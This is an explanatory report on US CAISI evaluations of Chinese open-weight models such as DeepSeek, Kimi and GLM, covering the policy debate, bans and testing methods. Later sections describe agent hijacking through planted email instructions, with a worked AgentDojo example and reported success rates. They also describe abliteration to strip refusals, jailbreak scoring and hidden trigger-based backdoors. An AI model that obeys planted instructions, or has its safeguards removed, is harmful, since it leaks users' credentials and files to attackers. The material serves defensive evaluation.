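# US government security evaluations of Chinese open-weight AI models

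## Open weights, the American testing body and the events since January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing unit inside the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it began publishing evaluations of AI models from Chinese developers, starting with DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and continuing with Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), both of Beijing. These developers release their models as "open weights", meaning anyone can download and run them. Federal agencies and state governors have barred some Chinese models from government devices and networks, and in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security disclosed an order that removes DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. The White House has also encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models of their own. Some observers see this policy as based on a security principle,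 while others see it as part of a commercial contest with China. Which view is right depends a good deal on how an office obtains a model and on what the government tested.

### What open weights are

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. When a user types a question, the computer multiplies and adds using these weights to produce an answer, a fragment of a word at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them, so those models are "closed". A developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on the internet. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyber attacks.

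A small office will seldom have the computing power to run the largest open-weight models itself, although many are far smaller. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would just about fit in the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200s, an expensive type of data-center processor. K3's "mixture of experts" design saves computation by using only some of the weights in each step, but the operator still has to store all of them.

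Open weights also differ from fully open-source software. Developers usually keep their training data private and can attach conditions to the download. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom license that lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers cannot take back a release. They can stop publishing new models or change the license for the next one, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working.

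Having the weights does not make a model easy to inspect. A programmer can read source code line by line to look for a hidden instruction, but nobody can yet do the same reliably with the trillions of numbers in a model's weights, so a government that wants to know how a model behaves has to run it and observe. Developers outside China also publish weights. When CAISI tested DeepSeek, one of the four American models it used for comparison was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

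### Four ways an office comes to use a Chinese model

An official who says an office "uses DeepSeek" may mean any of four arrangements, which differ in where the data goes and who can change the model.

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own service, either an app or a programming interface (API) that the customer's software calls. Whatever the user types, and any document they attach, goes to the developer's servers. The developer alone decides which version of the model responds, and it can retrain that version or add a new filter overnight without telling anyone. Most Americans first encountered DeepSeek this way. Its app was the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. When Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a ban that month, he spoke of "data-harvesting AI".

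Because the weights are public, an American cloud company can also download them and rent out access. Prompts then go to the cloud company, which has no technical need to pass them on to the developer. How long the company keeps them depends on its contract with the customer. The developer has no control over the cloud company's copy. The company can add filters, switch to a newer release, or "quantize" the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory, at some risk to accuracy. Two hosts may therefore serve slightly different versions of a model under the same name. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that tests through such hosts, or through the developer's own API, might give different results from its own, especially on security and safeguards.

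CAISI self-hosted GLM-5.2, downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and running them on servers it controlled. It used a version with 8 bits per weight because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Although the servers were in the cloud, this was self-hosting because CAISI controlled the running copy. With self-hosting, data stays on those servers unless other software on the same system sends it out. The user can also freeze the model at one version, train it further on in-house documents, or remove its refusals. The developer cannot access a downloaded copy, so it cannot fix faults in it either.

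An office can also buy a product from another company without learning that it contains a Chinese model, and often has no way to find out. The office's data goes to the seller and then to wherever the seller runs the model, which may be its own servers, an American cloud company or the developer's API. The seller can retrain and rename the model, but the customer cannot. This route most worried the House Homeland Security Committee, which requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The committee compared the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment and judged it worse, because workers can find and remove a radio on a cell tower, while an adapted model may carry no trace of its origin. Homeland Security's order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's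 DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

### Attacks and safeguards

Much of CAISI's security testing concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading a mailbox, editing files or running commands. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an agent reading it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. The victim is the person or office using the model, who may lose passwords or files. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. In that case the user is normally the one who means harm, and the victim is somebody else.

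Developers defend against both in two places. A model-level safeguard is a refusal habit trained into the weights, so it is included in every download, but anyone who holds the weights can remove it. One method is "abliteration", in which an engineer finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that whoever serves the model runs separately from the weights, such as a second program that checks each request for signs of weapons work. A user of a developer's app may therefore have both kinds of protection, while a self-hosted copy has only the trained habits unless whoever runs it adds filters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without such filters because self-hosting users would encounter it that way.

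### What CAISI is and what the White House asked of it

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's body for measurement and technical standards. The institute drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse and tested new models before their release with its British counterpart. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. It remained in NIST and has continued to work with the British institute, which now has "security" in its name. CAISI changed directors more than once in 2026.

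NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release for CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI tests models and works with industry, but it cannot ban a model, fine a developer or order an agency to uninstall anything.

Other bodies hold those powers. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an interagency council studies risky suppliers and recommends action. Three authorities can then issue an exclusion and removal order, which bars agencies from buying a supplier's products and requires them to remove any already installed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, these are the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security for civilian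 agencies and the Department of Defense for its own. Homeland Security based its order against DeepSeek on a recommendation from the council and "affiliated evidence", according to the Federal Register notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Agencies and state governors can separately ban software on the devices they manage.

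CAISI's influence is therefore indirect. It can inform government purchases, because under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, it supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a federal AI service. It can also give legislators arguments. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that, when the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped it would win votes for a bill against the use of DeepSeek on government devices. He had introduced the bill with a Democratic colleague almost eight months earlier.

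The instruction to test Chinese models comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the clause in a letter to Lutnick. It directs CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable ones) from China and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Read literally, the clause covers only political tests, and "as appropriate" allows CAISI to withhold the results.

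NIST interpreted the instruction more broadly. In its press release, it described a duty to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, left out the ending about talking points, and added other tasks from the plan. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. It must also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. The plan therefore provides a basis for security testing, but not in the clause that Khanna quoted. The tasks also give one small office two jobs with aims that conflict. A count of hijacked agents can help a buyer judge danger, while figures on adoption and relative capability mainly help the government track a competitor. CAISI has published both kinds of data in the same reports.

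### Chronology

The events began with DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched leading models even though the computing power had cost less than $6 million. Some in the industry doubted that figure. Officials reacted within days. The first bans came about eight months before CAISI published any test of a Chinese model, so they cannot have been based on its findings. The dates of those early measures are from Inside Global Tech.

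- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1 with open weights.
- January 24, 2025: The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's models in any capacity.
- January 28, 2025: The Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on Pentagon networks.
- About January 30, 2025: The House of Representatives' chief administrative officer barred staff from installing DeepSeek on House devices.
- January 31, 2025: NASA restricted DeepSeek, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices.
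- February 7, 2025: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act.
- February 10 and 11, 2025: The governors of New York and Virginia announced bans for their states.
- June 2025: Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- July 2025: The White House published America's AI Action Plan.
- September 30, 2025: CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1).
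- December 12, 2025: CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released on November 6.
- May 1, 2026: CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- July 2026: CAISI issued its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with July 8 on the cover and a share-price figure from July 17 inside.
- July 23, 2026: The British and American institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot launched the model.
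- July 24, 2026: Homeland Security dated its order against DeepSeek, the federal civilian ban, according to Bot Mutiny.
- July 27, 2026: Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.
- October 19, 2026: Homeland Security made the July order public, and the Federal Register printed the notice the next day.
- November 2026: The House Homeland Security Committee cited a NIST judgment on the cyber abilities of a Zhipu (Z.ai) model, which may come from the July assessment or from a later one.

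## Three views of the American policy

Most American officials and lawmakers who want to restrict Chinese models cite the developer's nationality as the reason. China's government and some Western developers reply that security is an excuse for protecting American AI companies. Others think nationality is the wrong basis for restrictions, whatever the motive. Some of them would let an office run any model that passes a common set of tests, while others worry about all highly capable open-weight models, including American ones.

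### The case against the makers

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest case for acting early in their joint report of November 20, 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The report begins with telephone equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 was a threat to American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI then spread to police departments, farms and power companies before the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote that each time the warning came early and the response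 "far too late". They therefore want Washington to act before a product has spread, which also means acting before there is much evidence of harm.

The committees then tried to show that Chinese models are already common in American business. These models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the report. For customer support, Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere built Composer 2,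 the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognized the base model.

None of these figures measures harm, and download counts are a poor guide even to use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, or download it a thousand times in automated tests and never deploy it. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

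Wide use is a danger only if something is wrong with the models or their makers. The chairmen wrote that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* (2025), Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had set out a legal basis for this worry. They pointed out that DeepSeek's terms put its service under Chinese law and that its privacy policy keeps user data in China. Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. The three urged President Trump to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress had passed to deal with TikTok.

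Pearl and his colleagues drew this evidence from DeepSeek's app and website. For an office that hosts its own copy of the weights, the same law is a threat only if the Chinese state can make a developer train something harmful into them before release. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, described a danger of this kind in testimony to the House science committee. He cited Anthropic research showing that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, which might be a date or a sign that the model is running inside an American organization. He said that deploying agents based on DeepSeek's models in American or allied organizations would be "a clear vector for national security risks". Of the arguments based on who made the model, his applies best to self-hosted weights. It is also very hard to confirm or rule out, because nobody can reliably find such a trigger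 by examining the weights.

The committees also argued that Beijing plans to make customers abroad depend on Chinese models. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the committees, leading Chinese developers can run at a heavy loss because state funds and state-owned shareholders support them and the state subsidizes their computing power. American developers struggle to match their prices. Once customers depend on the models, the Chinese developers can start charging large users. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

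The House Select Committee on China was blunter when it announced the findings, accusing China in the headline of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) of trying to get American companies "addicted". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, made a similar argument to the reporter Suzanne Smalley. In her article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), he said that Chinese leaders use "state policy and capital" to kill competition, and that companies will always neglect security for a lower initial cost.

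Copying is another part of the case. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They wrote that the companies reached the models through a gray market of resellers, called "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and conceal their activity. The agencies described copying as the core of the companies' development strategy, and called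 DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the copied data.

Some details in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those two models until August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems do not refute the main charge, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

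A larger difficulty is that copying harms American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rather than the user. The agencies addressed their advice to such companies, urging them to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence with one another. Training a DeepSeek model on Claude's answers does not make it less safe for a clinic that runs it on its own servers. The advisory strengthens the case against using Chinese models mainly as evidence about their suppliers, since a company that uses disguised accounts to evade one set of rules may evade others.

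The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other parts inside a product, so that buyers can find renamed Chinese models. Moolenaar had already asked for a wider federal ban when Homeland Security made its DeepSeek order public in October. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model" and a tool the Chinese Communist Party uses to spy and steal. He said his No Adversarial AI Act would ban "all foreign adversary AI models" from federal systems. Such a rule would be origin-based, meaning it restricts a model because of its developer's country.

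The best reply to this case is that open weights create much less dependence than Huawei's equipment did. A telephone carrier needs its supplier for repairs and updates, but a downloaded model keeps running even if its developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or stops exporting. The chairmen wrote that replacing a model can take months. DoorDash told them that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

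The idea of a single Chinese plan is also open to doubt. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a wide range of actors behind China's open models. It finds that their strategies for making money from the models are diverse and that the long-term viability of those strategies is uncertain. That sounds like a crowded industry looking for revenue, although the paper also discusses the government's support for it.

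This reply weakens the argument from dependence but does not refute it. A company that keeps an old model while its competitors upgrade will soon want the next version, and it may then have to accept the developer's terms. The reply also does not address the risk of a hidden trigger, since being able to replace a model in a week is little help to an office that has no reason to suspect it.

### The case that security covers for commerce

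The Chinese government responded on October 20, 2026, the day after Homeland Security made its order public. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the United States had used national security as a "pretext" for discriminating against Chinese AI companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The spokesperson called this a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said that it disrupted fair competition. The ministry wanted Washington to revoke the restrictions and appealed to understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Washington less than four weeks earlier. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry made the same complaint, objecting to "politicizing science, technology, economic and trade issues", as quoted in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

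The ministries have an obvious interest here, and they offered little evidence about DeepSeek's security. The commerce ministry cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. This does not address the worry Pearl and his colleagues raised about what Chinese law requires of a company when the intelligence agencies want its data.

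American officials have done more to support the charge of protectionism. When CAISI published its first evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the NIST press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership. Poor performance is a reason not to buy a model, but it does not make the model a threat. Lutnick's warning also covered all foreign AI, including French and Canadian models, although the only foreign models CAISI had tested were DeepSeek's.

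CAISI's wording was more cautious and is hard to reconcile with the word "dominates" in the title of MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. As quoted there, CAISI staff wrote that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that their measurements had known methodological limitations.

But the mixture of aims went beyond Lutnick's remarks. Of the press release's six key findings, three concerned hijacking, jailbreaks and Chinese Communist Party narratives, and three concerned performance, price and adoption. NIST summed them up by saying that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption".

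Officials used the Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026 in a similar way, although it measured the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Lutnick pointed to the assessment, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks supported him, according to *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Within two days of the assessment's publication, Sacks was citing it as good news for American business. He wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and that the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was the best indicator of who leads the world market.

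Members of Congress also combine the two concerns. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick in July 2026 that customers at home and abroad were moving to Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative to proprietary American ones. In the letter, which his office published, he cited an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. He also worried that defense contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, has treated open models largely as a matter of industrial competition. USCC's *Two Loops* argues that China's open models and its dominance in manufacturing strengthen each other, because factories and robots supply data that American developers cannot easily get.

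The House committees' first recommendation was to "Build the American Alternative." They had found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. They also asked whether American policy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, which is also a question of trade policy.

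Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, had described the policy in similar terms a month earlier. He told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the United States was fighting Chinese open models by obstructing distillation, by developing open models of its own, and by using procurement bans and congressional investigations to make Chinese models costly and politically risky for American companies. The article, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), also quoted experts who predicted that American agencies would pay more for worse tools. The committees went on to recommend action of all three kinds, though they presented it as a defense rather than as the hostility Ma had described.

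Western critics without ties to Beijing have made the charge too. Eric Hartford, an independent developer who adapts open models, called the 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that CAISI blurred the line between DeepSeek's own service and copies of its models run elsewhere, because it warned about national security while counting downloads as part of the spread of Chinese models. He also thought the comparisons were unfair because CAISI had not tested early American models, which had less safety training, or looked for American bias in American models. He further objected that outsiders could not reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks. Hartford saw nothing wrong with a government promoting its own industry, but he wanted it to "call it what it is".

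Hartford's distinction between the app and the weights is sound, and some of his complaints about the comparisons deserve an answer. He was wrong to say that CAISI tested no other open models, because gpt-oss was one of its four American models. He also spent much of the essay denying that DeepSeek's weights contain spyware, which the press release does not allege. He invited readers to run the model and monitor their network to see that it sends nothing. This check can show that a model does not contact its maker, but not whether an attacker can hijack an agent built on it. Hartford also has a stake in the argument, because he makes "uncensored" models and CAISI counted DeepSeek's readiness to answer malicious requests as a fault.

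The strongest answer to all these critics is that a government can have a commercial motive and still be right about a danger. If a model is easy to hijack, it is a risk regardless of Lutnick's boasting. Adoption figures can belong in a security report because a fault does more damage in a widely used product. Price is relevant too, because it helps explain how fast the product spreads. And if the danger lies in depending on a rival state's companies, a domestic alternative would address that danger as well as help industry.

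Other evidence also fits poorly with a campaign to protect sales. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no duty to promote American products, co-wrote the assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. In his August 2026 letter, Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. An office that wanted to discredit the models would have had good reason to keep publishing those results, although CAISI might have stopped for many reasons.

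American companies also have different interests. Developers that sell access to closed models would gain from a broad ban, while Airbnb, DoorDash and thousands of smaller firms would lose a supply of cheap models. Homeland Security's order applies to federal civilian agencies and does not cover Airbnb's customer service. It offers fairly modest protection for OpenAI's revenue, unless private buyers take it as a warning.

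### The case against judging by origin

Hartford's practical advice does not depend on his suspicions about motives. He told developers to test any model for vulnerabilities before building a product on it, and to add their own safeguards instead of trusting the model's trained refusals. The filters he suggested included Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. His advice amounts to an origin-neutral rule, which restricts any model that fails a stated test, whether foreign or domestic.

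The argument for such a rule is that a hijacked agent that emails a password to a criminal does the same harm whether its developer works in Hangzhou or San Francisco. A rule based on origin would allow an insecure American model and block a Chinese one that an office had tested and isolated from the internet.

A model's origin is also becoming hard to define. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, an American one. A rule based on nationality has to specify how much later training by an American company, if any, makes a Chinese model American, while a test of behavior does not.

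Much of the American technology industry supports the right to run open weights. On July 24, 2026, 32 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla, asked policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that organizations that hold the weights can control their own data, evaluate the model and adapt it. They also called distillation a widely used technique and wanted the law to deal with unlawful copying separately. But their statement was called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and in Xinhua's account they did not argue for Chinese models in particular. A signatory could consistently support both self-hosting and a federal ban on DeepSeek. Some signatories also have commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for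 instance, sells the processors that people use to run open models.

Pearl, Brock and Kumar proposed a compromise in the same CSIS commentary that asked Trump to ban DeepSeek. They wrote that governments outside the United States were reluctant to offend Beijing and could instead prohibit any AI model that fails to take safety into account or threatens privacy, security or digital sovereignty. One factor in judging safety would be whether the developer's government can force it to cooperate without legal process. A developer's nationality would therefore count as evidence but would not decide the matter. The rule could also apply to an American company if American law ever gave the government such a power.

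The main objection to a common test is that it may miss the fault that matters most. An ordinary evaluation would not find a trigger like the one Fist described unless the testers happened to set it off. The House committees likewise wrote that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If they are right, a buyer has to rely partly on trust in the maker, so the maker's legal position matters. An American developer could hide a trigger too, but an American court could order it to hand over its records. If tests cannot find the danger, however, CAISI's tests cannot prove it exists, and the case for a ban has to rest on law and intelligence.

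A second group objects to judging models by country of origin because it worries about what they can do. A developer cannot recall a published model that can find and exploit software flaws, and the likely victims are hospitals, banks and others who never chose to use it. The House committees supplied two examples that would be equally alarming if an American company had published the weights. They reported that an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. They also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese penetration-testing tool (software for finding ways into a network) running on a DeepSeek model.

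Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, shares this worry, writing that open-weight models present "unique challenges" for safety, but does not conclude that such releases should stop. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority because otherwise the world's developers will build on Chinese ones. Anthropic acted on a stricter version of the same reasoning about safety when it held back Mythos Preview, an American model, because of its capabilities.

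It is doubtful that governments could enforce a limit on open weights. Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An American ban would stop American developers from publishing, but Moonshot and Zhipu could carry on, and copies of earlier models would still circulate. The ban could therefore leave Chinese developers with even more of the market. The 32 signatories added that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Some conservatives want the government to protect open weights instead. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of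 them.

These are good objections to a national ban, but they do not show that the weights are safe. If Zhipu's model can build complete exploits, removing DeepSeek from federal computers would not stop criminals from using Zhipu's model. Addressing that danger would mostly require better defenses and some agreement with China, since each country can restrain only its own developers.

### Where the views part

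The disagreement is over seven questions, partly about facts that tests and documents can establish and partly about what a government may reasonably demand of a supplier.

- Are Chinese models easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones, and is nationality the reason? If American open-weight models with similar safety training are equally weak, a common test would catch both. A large gap between otherwise similar models would help the House committees.
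- Do a model's political answers endanger its users? The committees' chairmen regard the assumptions of Chinese developers as a form of influence on American companies. Hartford regards them as the ordinary effect of Chinese training data and censorship law. Either way, someone has to explain why CAISI stopped publishing the results.
- Do figures on capability, price and cyber skill measure a danger or a competitor? Sacks found reassurance in the American lead over Kimi K3. Four months later the House committees wrote that, in cybersecurity, nobody could safely assume a six-month lead.
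- What can still go wrong when the weights run on the user's own servers? Hartford's answer is mostly ordinary engineering problems, while Fist fears behavior that no one has yet triggered. Much of the case for an origin-based rule depends on how likely Fist's danger is.
- Do the bans match the risks? A rule made for security should distinguish between DeepSeek's app and an isolated copy of its weights, or give a reason for treating them alike.
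- Would an American model with the same faults face the same restriction? This is mainly a question of principle. A government might fairly treat two equally weak models differently if a rival state can give secret orders to the maker of one of them. It would then have to admit that it was judging the maker, and that a good test result could not clear the model.
- What have other governments done? Countries with no large AI companies to protect have less reason to invent a threat, so their restrictions count for something. They count for less where a government was following Washington's lead or had objected only to the way DeepSeek's app handles personal data.

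## Hijacking and jailbreak tests: are Chinese models easier to turn against their users?

Axios quoted one reaction to CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation: "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. Whether its results support a claim about Chinese models in general depends on how the tests work, which American models CAISI chose for comparison and what protections each model had around it.

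### Staging a hijacking

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email the agent opens as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish an email it should only read from instructions it should follow. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, traces hijacking to this lack of separation and describes how to measure hijacking.

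For the experiments in the post, the testers used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has four settings, each with simulated tools that an agent can use: a workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The testers give the agent an ordinary task from a user and hide an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, they count it as hijacked. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

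Suppose the user asks the agent to read this week's emails about the office picnic and put the date in the calendar. One email, from an outsider, includes an instruction below some ordinary picnic talk to send the word "banana" to an address outside the office. An agent that enters the date and sends nothing has resisted the attack, while one that sends "banana" counts as hijacked even if it also enters the date correctly. The user may never notice the hijacking, because the picnic is in the calendar as requested. If the testers run 20 versions of this scenario and the agent sends "banana" in three of them, the attack success rate is 15 percent.

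CAISI added some damaging tasks to AgentDojo to better reflect what a real attacker would want: downloading and running an untrusted program, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and writing a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI frequently got the agent to do these tasks.

The agent in these experiments ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model that was then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, developing them on some user tasks and measuring them on others, and the success rate rose to 81 percent. The new attacks were written for the workspace setting but also worked in the other three. A model can therefore score well against familiar attacks and still be easy to hijack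 for someone who spends a few days studying it.

The number of attempts also matters, because a model may respond differently each time and an attacker can usually send more than one email. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. CAISI took five attacker tasks with an average success rate of 57 percent and tried each attack 25 times. Applied to the 57 percent average, the formula predicts near-certain success, but the average rose only to 80 percent because some attacks worked nearly every time while others rarely worked at all. CAISI therefore advises looking at each task separately, since an agent that sends a stranger a harmless note has done far less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

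### Scoring malicious requests

In jailbreak tests, the testers pose as a user who means harm. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes CAISI's current method. For hacking, CAISI wrote 30 requests that each state a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because a security professional might ask for much of the same help for good reasons. It gives the model each request without a jailbreak, then again with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks it found to work best on that model. A second language model grades whether the answer fully complies.

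CAISI also measures how much relevant detail each answer contains by checking for keywords specific to the request. A jailbroken model may still give a vague or useless answer. If CAISI counted only refusals, it would score that answer as a successful attack.

For biology, CAISI uses a private set of sensitive questions and scores answers on compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts as much as a correct one. The score measures how willing a model is to answer, and only loosely how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

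### The DeepSeek results of September 2025

CAISI's first evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It tested hijacking with AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on "U.S. frontier models" to follow the planted instructions, according to NIST's press release. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login credentials.

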